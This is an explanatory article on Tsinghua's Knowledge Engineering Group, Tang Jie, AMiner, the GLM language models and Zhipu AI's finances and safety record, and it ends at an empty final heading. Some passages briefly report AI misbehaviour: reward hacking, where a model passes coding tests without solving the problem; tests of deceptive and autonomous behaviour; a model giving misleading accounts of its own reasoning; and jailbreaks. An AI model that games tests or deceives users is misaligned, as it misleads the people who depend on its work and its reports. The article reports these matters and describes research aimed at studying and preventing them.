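# Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, Tang Jie and the origins of GLM and Zhipu AI

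## From a Tsinghua data-mining laboratory to a listed AI company

The Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) is a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tang Jie, one of its professors, built the academic search engine AMiner and led the work on GLM (General Language Model), a family of language models. In 2019 he co-founded Zhipu AI, which has used the name Z.ai outside China since July 2025. Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and publishes some of the strongest models that anyone can download.

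A language model is a program that predicts text from the text around it. Its parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training. Developers first pretrain a model on large amounts of text, then post-train it to follow instructions, reason and carry out tasks. An open-weight model is one whose developers publish its parameters, also called weights, for anyone to download, run and modify.

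### The laboratory

KEG is older than Tang's career. Its founder was Wang Kehong, a mathematical logician by training who helped develop Chinese computers in the 1960s and 1970s. According to his Tsinghua department's obituary, *王克宏教授生平* ("The Life of Professor Wang Kehong"), he spent 1992 and 1993 at Purdue University and then turned to knowledge engineering (putting facts into a form that computers can search and reason over) for the internet. He taught the department's first course in the subject and set up the laboratory. The obituary doesn't include the laboratory's founding date, but the group's profile on OpenI, a Chinese platform for sharing AI code, gives it as 1996. Some secondary accounts credit Li Juanzi with founding KEG in 2001, which seems to be a confusion with the year Li joined the department.

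Li studies the semantic web, the effort to annotate web pages so that software can use their meaning as well as their wording. In *Juanzi LI*, a Tsinghua University staff profile, Li describes work on matching the categories of one database to those of another, tracking topics in the news, and developing an expert-finding method that went into AMiner. Li led a project on news-markup software that Xinhua, the state news agency, used in its editing systems.

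Tang received his doctorate from Tsinghua in 2006 and worked on data mining and social networks, including how people in a network influence one another. That same year, his group launched ArnetMiner, later renamed AMiner, which combines the two fields. It extracts facts from web pages and treats the researchers it finds as a social network.

### How AMiner works

*ArnetMiner*, a paper by Tang, Zhang and colleagues for the 2008 KDD data-mining conference, described the whole system. It had to identify each researcher and work out which papers each had written and what each knew about.

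To build the profiles, the software searches Google for a researcher's name, and a classifier picks the page most likely to be a homepage, using clues such as whether the name appears in the title or web address. The software then splits the page into small units and gives each one every label that might apply. An image, for instance, could be a portrait or an email address. A statistical model called a conditional random field then chooses the most probable sequence of labels for the whole page at once. This helps because each label depends on those around it, so a year that follows "Ph.D." is probably the date of a doctorate.

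To test the method, seven annotators labelled 898 pages by hand. The method reached an average F1 of 83.37% (F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that are extracted). A classifier that handled each property separately reached 73.57%, and a rule-learning tool 53.44%. When the researchers removed the dependence between neighbouring labels, F1 fell by 11.28%, so this dependence accounts for roughly all of the method's lead over the classifier.

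Names were harder. Bibliographic databases list authors by name, and Chinese names in Latin letters collide constantly. In the group's test data 40 different people had written the 109 papers by "Lei Wang", and even the 21 papers by "Jie Tang" came from two people. The method represents each paper by the words in its record and each person by the average of the papers assigned to them so far. It also records links between papers, with a weight for each kind: 0.2 for the same venue, 0.3 for a citation, 0.7 for a shared co-author, 1.0 for a correction from a user. Co-authors at one or more removes count as well, with a weight of 0.7 to the power τ, where τ is the length of the chain. The software assigns paper x to the person y for whom this sum is smallest:

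f(y, x) = D(x, y) + Σ D(x, x′) · (sum of the weights of the links between x and x′)

D is a distance between word profiles, and the sum runs over the other papers x′. It makes sense to read the second term as counting only the linked pairs that an assignment would split between two people. As printed, the formula counts every linked pair, so the term could not affect the choice.

An example extended from one in the paper shows the effect. Three papers carry the name David Mitchell. Paper A has Andrew Mark as co-author, paper B has Fernando Mulford as second author, and paper C has no co-author. The user tells the software there are two Mitchells. Suppose A and C are already assigned to different Mitchells, and the wording of B is at a distance of 0.6 from A and 0.5 from C (invented figures). On wording alone, B would go to C's Mitchell. But Mark and Mulford once wrote a paper together, which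 links A to B with a weight of 0.7² = 0.49, and both papers appeared at the same conference, which adds 0.2. Separating B from A therefore adds a penalty of 0.6 × 0.69, or about 0.41. This raises the total for C's Mitchell to 0.91, against 0.6 for A's, so the software assigns B to A's Mitchell.

The software repeats this for every paper, recalculates each person's average profile and the importance of each word, and stops when no paper moves. On 14 test names it averaged an F1 of 91.39%, against 80.64% for a clustering method that ignored the links. Shared co-authors contributed more than any other link. The test was fairly easy, though, because six of the names came from the laboratory itself and the researchers supplied the true number of people behind each name, which the operator of a real library would not know. The simpler method did better on some names, including "Yi Li".

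What each person knew about was a question of topics. Tang and colleagues' Author-Conference-Topic model treats the writing of a paper as a series of random draws. For each word, the model picks one of the co-authors at random and then a topic from that author's personal mix; the topic supplies both the word and a venue. The probability of a word w in a paper d is then

P(w | d) = Σ P(w | z) · P(z | x) · P(x | d)

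with the sum running over all topics z and all co-authors x. Nobody can observe the topics directly, so the software starts from finished papers and works back, by repeated sampling, to the mixes that plausibly produced them. One of the topics it found gave high probability to "language" and "parsing", to researchers such as Eugene Charniak, and to the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The researchers named it "natural language processing" afterwards.

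Topics alone were too coarse for search and made the results worse, so the group multiplied the topic probability by an ordinary keyword score. Based on human ratings of the results, the combination reached an overall mean average precision (a measure that rewards relevant results near the top) of 71.0%, against 61.0% for keywords alone. For finding people, the system's main purpose, the figures were 89.6% and 73.4%. Two variants that treated the venue differently reached only about 64% overall.

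In 2008 the system held 448,470 researcher profiles. Tang says on his own page that it now covers over 136 million researchers and 200 million papers. The paper has since won a test-of-time award from SIGKDD, the data-mining society.

### The move to language models

The 2008 paper already used the term "language model", but for a formula over word counts. The group, which long released its models under the name THUDM, writes of its origins, "We started with social networks and graphs, and always love them". The publications on Tang's page deal for years with influence, friendship and networks, then with neural networks that operate on graphs, and only from about 2022 mostly with large models. One paper from that year links the earlier and later work, since its subject, OAG-BERT, is a language model for academic search services.

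Tang moved to much larger models at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, where he led a project called WuDao. In June 2021 the academy presented WuDao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model. The comparison favored WuDao 2.0 because it was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the parameters for each piece of text, whereas GPT-3 used all of its parameters every time. Still, the project gave Tang and his students experience of training at a scale that a university laboratory could hardly have paid for.

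GLM, a method that trains a model to regenerate passages cut out of a text, developed alongside it. Tang and six co-authors published the method at the ACL conference in 2022. A paper on GLM-130B, an English and Chinese model with 130 billion parameters, followed at another conference in 2023.

### The company

Tang and Li founded Zhipu in 2019 with other Tsinghua researchers, before WuDao and the GLM paper. In the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, the board of the company, then registered in English as Knowledge Atlas Technology, writes that "enabling machines to think like humans" has been its sole objective since the founding. The name "Knowledge Atlas" points to KEG's earlier work on mapping knowledge, and the laboratory's best-known product in 2019 was a search engine, though the founders may remember their objective as the board describes it. HKEX's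 *Change of Company English Name* announced the switch to Z.AI Co., Ltd. in July 2026, which brought the registered name into line with the brand.

Zhang Peng is the chief executive, Liu Debing is the chairman and Tang is the chief scientist. The stock-data service etnet lists Li as a non-executive director. No single shareholder controls the company. According to DIGITIMES, filings from 2025 showed that Tang held 7.4% of the shares, while Liu owned only 0.3% directly but controlled about 17.4% of the votes through a shareholding platform. Together with Li, Zhang and other allies, the two men held just under 37% of the votes. The founders therefore have considerable influence, but other shareholders could in principle outvote them.

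AMiner also moved from the university to Zhipu. The Bamboo Works' *Knowledge Atlas Tech Joint (2513.HK)* lists it among Zhipu's products, alongside the company's chatbot, while Tang's university page still describes it as a system his research group developed. The GLM technology is likewise shared between the university and the company. Students and professors publish the methods as academic papers, and Zhipu sells services that run on the models.

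The researchers never fully left Tsinghua for the company. Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring* notes that Tang is Zhipu's chief scientist and also directs a research centre for foundation models (large general-purpose models) at Tsinghua. Li remains a professor in KEG. Xu Bin, a colleague of both, lists a 2025 award for GLM's "Key Technologies and Large-scale Applications" among his honours on a Tsinghua University page.

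The author lists also make it hard to separate the laboratory from the company. GLM-130B has 19 authors. Four of them, including Tang, had written the original GLM paper, and another is Peng Zhang, Zhipu's chief executive. A Xiaohan Zhang appears on several of the group's later papers, and Zhipu has an executive director of that name. This is probably one person, but the match rests on the name alone. The lists do not show who paid for the work or who decided to release it. On his page, Tang credits GLM-130B and ChatGLM, the chatbot that followed, to "we, together with a big research team", without distinguishing the laboratory from the company.

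### Among the "six tigers"

Investors and journalists count Zhipu among China's "six tigers", a group of young companies building large models that also includes Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied under Tang and co-wrote the GLM paper with six others, so two of the six companies trace back in part to the same laboratory.

Zhipu has raised money from private and public investors. Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Ant Group, Xiaomi and the venture firm HongShan invested about 2.5 billion yuan (roughly $350 million) in 2023, and a Saudi fund, Prosperity7, joined a $400 million round in May 2024. State investors became more prominent as the listing approached. Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) also mentions 500 million yuan from Zhuhai Huafa, a state-owned group in southern China.

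In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which bars American suppliers from selling it controlled technology without a licence. The department said the company's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. Entity List notices give a reason but not the evidence, so outsiders have little basis for judging the denial. In practice, the listing affected Zhipu's supply of chips.

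In a short report published in June 2025, OpenAI described Zhipu as a leader in a Chinese effort to lock the country's systems and standards into emerging markets before American or European rivals could. It cited Zhipu's offices abroad, its contacts with Communist Party officials and its offers of AI infrastructure to foreign governments. OpenAI is not a neutral source, since it competes for the same customers and had started its own programme for foreign governments a month earlier. But Zhipu confirms the sales strategy in its 2025 results, where it writes of exporting "national-level large model infrastructure" on a "sovereign AI" model.

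Zhipu's valuation is very large relative to its revenue. Its listing on 8 January 2026 raised about HK$4.35 billion, according to Linklaters (2026), the company's law firm, and Caproasia puts its market value at the end of that day at $7.4 billion. Revenue for 2025 was 724.3 million yuan (about $100 million), up 131.9% on the year before, and nearly three-quarters of it came from installing models on customers' own machines. The company lost 4.72 billion yuan that year. Research and development alone cost 3.18 billion yuan, more than four times the revenue. By late August 2026 the market value had nonetheless reached about $62 billion, and the company was using its shares to raise far more than the listing had brought in. In June it announced plans to raise 15 billion yuan through a second listing in Shanghai, as Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026)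 reported. A sale of new shares in July raised about $4 billion, according to Linklaters (2026). The company raised about $5 billion more in September, with about $2 billion from shares and about $3 billion from bonds convertible into shares. TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) lists the intended uses, including computing power, the next GLM models and a "fully self-training system".

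## How the GLM models work and how they were released

GLM began as an attempt to combine two ways of training a language model. Google's BERT learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, which suits tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable. OpenAI's GPT models were better suited to writing because they learned to predict the next word from the words before it. *GLM* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2021) proposed a single method for both, called blank infilling, in which the model learns to restore missing stretches of text word by word.

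### Blank infilling

Training works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software picks random stretches of text, averaging about three tokens each, until they make up at least 15% of the text. It replaces each stretch with a single blank, whatever its length, and shuffles the removed stretches. The model then regenerates them in the shuffled order, each from left to right.

Take the sentence "She left her keys at home" and suppose the software removes "her" and "at home". (That is half the sentence, far more than usual, but it makes the steps easier to follow.) The remaining text is "She left ___ keys ___". Suppose also that the shuffle puts "at home" first. The model predicts "at" from the remaining text, then "home" from the remaining text plus "at", then a marker that ends the stretch. When it gets to "her", it can already use "at home". Writing C for the remaining text,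 training tries to increase

log p(at | C) + log p(home | C, at) + log p(her | C, at home)

plus a similar term for each end marker. For a text with m removed stretches s₁ … sₘ, the general objective is

max over θ of E_z [ Σᵢ log p_θ(s_{zᵢ} | C, s_{z₁}, …, s_{zᵢ₋₁}) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, z for a random order of the stretches, E_z for the average over such orders, and i runs from 1 to m. The probability of a stretch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

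Attention lets a model use other tokens when it processes one. In GLM, each token in the remaining text can attend to the rest of that text, both before and after it, but never to the removed stretches, because that would reveal what the model has to regenerate. Tokens in the removed stretches can attend to all of the remaining text and to everything the model has regenerated so far.

Each token also carries two position numbers. The first is its place in the remaining text, and all tokens of a removed stretch share the number of their blank. The second is the place within the stretch, and is 0 for the remaining text. A start marker opens each stretch:

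| Input | She | left | blank | keys | blank | start | at | home | start | her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Token to predict | | | | | | at | home | end | her | end |

The position numbers don't show how long a missing stretch is, so the model has to learn when to stop. It needs this ability when answering a question, because nobody knows the length of the answer in advance.

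BERT predicts its hidden tokens independently, so it couldn't use "at" to help predict "home", and it needs the number of missing tokens beforehand. GPT would have to predict "her" from "She left" alone. But when a blank runs to the end of a text, GLM's task is almost the same as GPT's, so Du and colleagues trained some versions for writing by mixing in blanks that covered between half and all of a document.

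Du and colleagues compared GLM with BERT by pretraining both models on the same books and Wikipedia text and testing them on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. With 340 million parameters each, GLM averaged 77.0 and BERT 72.0. GLM scored 82.9 against 81.5 for RoBERTa, a descendant of BERT trained on much more text, even though GLM had trained for only half as many steps. Adding the document-length blanks lowered GLM's average from 77.0 to 75.7. They also report that GLM beat a GPT model of the same size trained on the same data.

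The 5-point lead over BERT may not come from blank infilling alone, because the two models answered the tests differently. BERT used a classifier added for each task, while GLM filled in a blank. To classify a review, for instance, the software appends "It's really ___" and compares the probabilities GLM assigns to "good" and "bad". If these were 0.06 and 0.02 (invented figures), the probability that the review is positive would be 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 75%.

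### GLM-130B

With GLM-130B, the group tried the method at almost 400 times the size. They trained the model between 6 May and 3 July 2022 on 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *GLM-130B*). The model processed 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English. Much of the Chinese text came from a collection built for the WuDao project. Blank infilling, mostly with long blanks at the end of a text, made up 95% of the training. The other 5% used worked examples of tasks.

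The main difficulty was keeping training from collapsing. To save memory and time, the group did most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which cover a limited range. In a model this large, some values grew beyond that range, and the loss (the measure of prediction error) would shoot up. More than 30 preliminary trials failed. DeepNorm, a different way of rescaling the values between layers, helped. The researchers also noticed that the gradients, which determine how much training changes each parameter, jumped a few steps before each collapse. The jumps usually started in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers.

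Their cure was to shrink the gradients in that layer. The software replaces each embedding e with

α · e + (1 − α) · copy(e)

where no gradient passes through the copy. The sum is still e, so the model's output doesn't change, but with α = 0.1 only a tenth of the gradient gets through. The final run had three late spikes, and further shrinking dealt with those as well.

Zeng and colleagues chose GLM-130B's size so that it would fit on one server. At 16 bits per parameter, the model needs about 260 gigabytes of memory, and the server's chips have 320. They then compressed the parameters to 4 bits each, which reduced the total to about 65 gigabytes and let the model run on four RTX 3090 gaming graphics cards. Accuracy fell by 0.74% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and rose by 0.05% on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam. The uncompressed model was only 0.9%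 better on MMLU than GPT-3, which dated from 2020. But OpenAI had never published GPT-3's parameters, whereas a laboratory could run GLM-130B with a few thousand dollars' worth of graphics cards.

### ChatGLM and the end of blank infilling

GLM-130B could complete text but was not yet a chatbot. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group, spurred by ChatGPT, wrote its own prompts and answers and post-trained the model on them. The resulting chatbot went online on 14 March 2023. The same day, the group released ChatGLM-6B, a version with 6.2 billion parameters that could run on a single consumer graphics card. It attracted far more attention than the group had expected. That year, people downloaded the group's open models over 10 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

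The first ChatGLM-6B scored only 25.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%, and 1.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. ChatGLM2-6B reached 45.2% and 25.9% in June 2023, and GLM-4-9B, a somewhat larger model, reached 74.7% and 84.0% a year later. Much of the improvement came from training data, which grew from about one trillion tokens to ten trillion while the models stayed small. The group also found that models with the same pretraining loss did equally well on tasks regardless of size, and that scores on MMLU and GSM8K rose above chance only once the loss had fallen far enough.

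Zhipu began selling access to GLM-4, its best model at the time, in January 2024, but did not publish the model's weights. In June it published the weights of a smaller version with 9 billion parameters. In July 2025 it released the weights of its flagship model, GLM-4.5.

Ordinary next-word prediction replaced blank infilling at some point in these years, but the accounts of pretraining in the ChatGLM and GLM-4.5 papers don't date the change. In 2024 Zeng and colleagues still described a position encoding for GLM-4 that allowed for the two position numbers. In the GLM-4.5 paper, filling gaps appears only as a technique for source code, where it helps a model complete the middle of a file. The models therefore kept the name GLM after dropping the method it came from, probably by mid-2025 at the latest.

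### Larger models that use a fraction of their parameters

*GLM-4.5* (2025), a paper by a joint Zhipu and Tsinghua team, introduced the group's first mixture of experts under the GLM name. Most of the model's layers contain 160 small networks called experts. For each token, a routing component selects eight of them, and a ninth is always active. The model has 355 billion parameters, all of which have to be in memory, but it uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. It therefore needs about as much computation as a conventional model a tenth of its size.

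| Model | Released | Parameters | Used per token | Pretraining tokens | Longest input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 130 billion | all | 400 billion | 2,048 |
| ChatGLM-6B | March 2023 | 6.2 billion | all | about 1 trillion | 2,048 |
| GLM-4-9B | June 2024 | 9 billion | all | about 10 trillion | 128,000 (1 million in a trial version) |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 128,000 |
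| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 200,000 |

The team made GLM-4.5 deeper and narrower than comparable models, with more layers and fewer experts in each, because deeper models had been better at reasoning in its experiments. In the team's own comparison across 12 benchmarks, GLM-4.5 came third overall, with about half the parameters of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese rival. It fixed 64.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software.

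GLM-5 doubled the total size and changed how attention works. In ordinary attention, every token draws on all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. *GLM-5* (2026) describes the switch to DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a design from the company behind DeepSeek-R1. A small indexer scores the earlier tokens for relevance, and the model draws only on the top 2,048, which is about 1% of them by the end of a 200,000-token text. The scoring also takes computation, and the team reports that the new design reduces attention computation overall by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for long texts.

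The GLM-5 team calls the method "lossless by construction", which slightly overstates its results. When the team converted the nearly finished model to sparse attention, the score on one long-text test rose from 79.7 to 86.0, but the score on another fell from 66.3 to 63.0. Alternatives that need less computation did much worse. In a separate experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model, limiting every other layer to a fixed window of nearby text lowered the score on a test with 128,000-token inputs by 30 points. Converting another small model to sparse attention lowered its score on the same test by only 0.35 points.

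### Reinforcement learning on coding tasks

GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 owe much of their coding ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The GLM-5 team built more than 10,000 practice environments from real software projects in nine programming languages. Each is based on a reported problem and the fix a programmer wrote for it. The environment contains the project as it was before the fix, along with tests that fail until the problem is solved and tests that already pass and should continue to. The model can edit files and run commands over many steps, and the tests determine its score.

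The model makes several attempts at each task, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The objective printed in both papers is the mean of these differences, which is always zero. Methods of this kind normally multiply each difference by the attempt's log-probability, and the teams presumably did the same.

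On long tasks, some attempts take far longer than others, and chips sit idle while they wait for the slow ones to finish. For GLM-5, one group of chips therefore generates attempts continuously while another updates the model. A long attempt can start under one version of the model and finish under a later one. The software discards attempts that began too many versions ago, and ignores individual tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model produced them. It also leaves out attempts that failed only because the practice environment crashed.

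Tests can reward a model for passing them without solving the problem. For another set of tasks, done through a command line, the team had an AI agent revise the environments to make such shortcuts harder.

*GLM-5* reports an average improvement of about 20% on eight benchmarks over its predecessor, GLM-4.7. That figure reflects the larger size, extra data and new training combined, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

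### From GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.4

Zhipu released four further versions in 2026. GLM-5.1 came out in April. It kept the GLM-5 base and refined the post-training to let the model work on one coding task for up to eight hours. GLM-5.2 followed in June. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, it has 753 billion parameters, still uses 40 billion per token, and accepts up to a million tokens, five times as many as GLM-5. That is enough for the code of a sizeable software project and a long record of the model's work on it.

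GLM-5.3 improved through post-training alone. Its Hugging Face page labels its architecture as a mixture of experts with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, the combination GLM-5 also uses.

Zhipu released GLM-5.4 to subscribers on 23 November 2026. The model changed the architecture again and is the company's first flagship to use a Loop Transformer. In a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer processes a token once. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes Zhipu's explanation that a Loop Transformer runs a group of layers several times, each time refining the result of the previous pass. If ten layers run three times, the model has the depth of thirty layers and needs as much computation, but it stores the parameters of only ten.

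Zhipu says GLM-5.4 is comparable to models with two to three trillion parameters. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) noted that the company had published neither a parameter count nor benchmark results at launch, so the claim is hard to assess. The model accepts images. Zhipu has announced its next model will be considerably larger.

### Licences

The early ChatGLM models came with the group's own licence, which required companies to register before using the weights commercially. Zhipu later adopted the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5 Scales Up* lists GLM-5 under this licence, and The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* does the same for GLM-5.2.

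Zhipu broke the pattern with GLM-5.3 by publishing the weights only after a delay, and the Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* lists a licence called "glm-5.3" instead of MIT. The company still uses the MIT licence for *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a related model that takes images.

Zhipu did not release GLM-5.4's weights at launch. It said it planned to release them after "necessary safety hardening", and that outside developers would get access through its programming interface (API) once it had completed a safety assessment. The API opened nine days after the launch, on 2 December, at the previous model's price, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Zhipu does not appear to have released the weights by then.

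### Chinese chips and the computing shortage

The group trained GLM-130B on Nvidia chips, which have been harder for Zhipu to buy since the Entity List decision. For GLM-5, the company adapted its software to seven Chinese chip platforms, including those of Huawei, Moore Threads and Cambricon. During post-training, it also prepared the model for compression to 4-bit precision, which had allowed GLM-130B to run on consumer graphics cards.

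TechBriefly (2026) reported that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. In describing its work on Chinese chips, the GLM-5 team covers low-level code and the software for running the model, but doesn't claim to have trained the model on them, which is much harder than running it.

At least some of the reinforcement learning experiments probably ran on Nvidia chips, because they used a routine written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The routine quickly picked the top 2,048 tokens, but the team found that it made performance collapse within a few steps because it didn't always pick the same tokens for the same input. The use of CUDA isn't conclusive, since some Chinese chips can run adapted CUDA code, but the claim that training used only Huawei chips needs better evidence than a short news item.

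Zhipu ran short of computing power in February 2026, the month it released GLM-5. Such models are expensive to run even with sparse attention, because a single coding task can involve hundreds of steps and a very long text. In April the company charged $1.40 per million input tokens for GLM-5.1, up from $1.00 for GLM-5, and roughly doubled its subscription prices. The shortage is a plausible reason for the increases, though Zhipu may also have raised prices because customers would pay more for a better model.

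## What Tang Jie and Zhipu have said and promised about safety

Zhipu's most specific safety promise, and the easiest to check, is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's list of the first sixteen signatories included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company on it.

### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

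The signatories promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, explain how it chose them, and give examples. As an invented example, a threshold might be that a model can guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen. The company also has to describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, it promises not to develop or release the model.

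Each company was to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them. They let companies withhold details that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information, but not the whole framework.

Zhipu missed the deadline. More than a year later, it chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" in a survey for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven of the nine companies in the index had signed in Seoul, and only Zhipu and the French company Mistral had no framework. Zhipu does not appear to have published one since.

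The gap matters more for Zhipu than for a company that only sells access to its models. Such a company can tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model after release. Zhipu can't take back weights once people have downloaded them, so it needs to decide beforehand which abilities would make a model too dangerous to publish. It may have done so internally, but outsiders have no threshold to hold it to.

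In December 2024 Zhipu also signed a set of safety commitments from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body with government backing. The seventeen signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, agreed to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose what their models can and can't do, and support research on the safety of advanced AI. They don't have to publish thresholds, so the commitments are easier to keep and compliance is harder to check.

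### The AI Safety Index

Zhipu's latest grade in the index is D−, or 0.88 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, which put it fifth of nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66). Zhipu scored highest of the three Chinese companies, but its lead over Alibaba (0.87) is too small to mean much.

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the domains they know, weighting each indicator as they see fit. The institute averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade. Zhipu got a D (1.12) in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

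| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F |
| Current harms | D | C− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C− | D |
| Overall | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |

Zhipu improved only in current harms, the domain that relies most on tests of the models. The other domains depend heavily on what a company publishes about its practices. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure, and some of its reviewers found "not much to evaluate" in Zhipu's governance. The F in risk assessment is easier to defend, because Zhipu told the institute that it had commissioned no independent safety tests before releasing its most capable model.

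Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. It described a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and building filters. It also said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. The institute did not verify these answers. Even if they are accurate, a rollback affects only Zhipu's own service, not copies of the model on other people's computers.

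Another question was whether companies had tried training their models further to make them better at dangerous tasks. This is an important test for an open-weight model, since anyone with the weights can do the same. Zhipu had tried it for deceptive and autonomous behaviour, but not for biology, chemistry or cyberattacks.

When asked whether it had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) under control, Zhipu said it had an internal one but hadn't published it because the field was developing rapidly and the solutions were still uncertain. Reviewers wrote that leaving the matter entirely to government guidance would be "complete passivity". Chinese law requires AI services to remove unlawful content, correct their models and report incidents to the authorities, but these rules mostly concern a model's output. Official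 guidance from 2025 calls for preventing a loss of human control over AI, but it isn't binding.

Chinese developers commonly disclose little about safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine of them, including Zhipu, between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 models, only nine of which had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately.

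### Tang's talk and his July letter

Tang spoke about AGI at length on 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu's listing, at a Beijing conference called AGI-Next. He argued that large models are following the path of human learning, first memorising, then reasoning, and eventually reflecting on themselves. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates his description of one later step as "letting machines explain their own behavior", including why a model had produced something and what its goals were. Tang thought AI might one day be conscious, and said he was "somewhat supportive" of exploring whether models could be self-aware.

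He presented self-explanation as a step towards greater intelligence. It would also be useful for safety if the explanations were true, but a model can give a convincing reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

In the panel discussion that followed, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, raised the danger of AI that acts on its own. In Geopolitechs' transcript, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Lin worries less about models saying the wrong thing than about them doing the wrong thing. Tang talked about efficiency, arguing that developers should measure how much intelligence they gain for the resources they use. ChinaTalk cut the Chinese transcript by half, so its English version isn't enough to establish that Tang ignored the danger Lin raised.

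Safety had a definite place in his plans by the summer. On 11 July he sent employees a letter announcing the "Touch High" plan, which put AGI research ahead of short-term commercial results. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, in the translation by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The plan has four priorities:

- long tasks, such as complex engineering projects
- systems of AI agents that debate, review one another's code and allocate resources
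- "fully self-training", in which AI systems create new knowledge by working with or against each other
- safety governance, meaning constraints that grow stronger as the models become more capable

The first three priorities make the fourth harder to achieve. Agents that work for longer and divide the work among themselves take more steps that no person sees. Self-training could also remove some of the human examples and judgments that now shape how a model behaves. In describing safety governance, Tang at least acknowledges that safeguards have to keep up, also the idea behind the thresholds in the Seoul commitments. Press reports of the letter mention no thresholds, staff, budget or deadline for the safety work.

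According to TechNode, the letter named mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers, as a major area of safety research. Researchers in this field look for patterns in a network's internal numbers that correspond to particular ideas. For example, they might find a pattern that appears when a model is about to deceive a user, then suppress it to see whether the answer changes. In principle, researchers could use the method to check a model's account of itself. One of the index's reviewers objected to the AI industry's reliance on it, arguing that "detection is not prevention" and that it ignores the circumstances in which people use a model.

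Evidence of what the letter changed is hard to find. The figure of more than ten safety staff predates the letter, and their listed work does not include interpretability. Zhipu does not appear to have published a substantial interpretability study since. The clearest change has been in how Zhipu releases models. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and opened GLM-5.4 to outside developers only after a safety assessment.

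### What KEG and Zhipu have published

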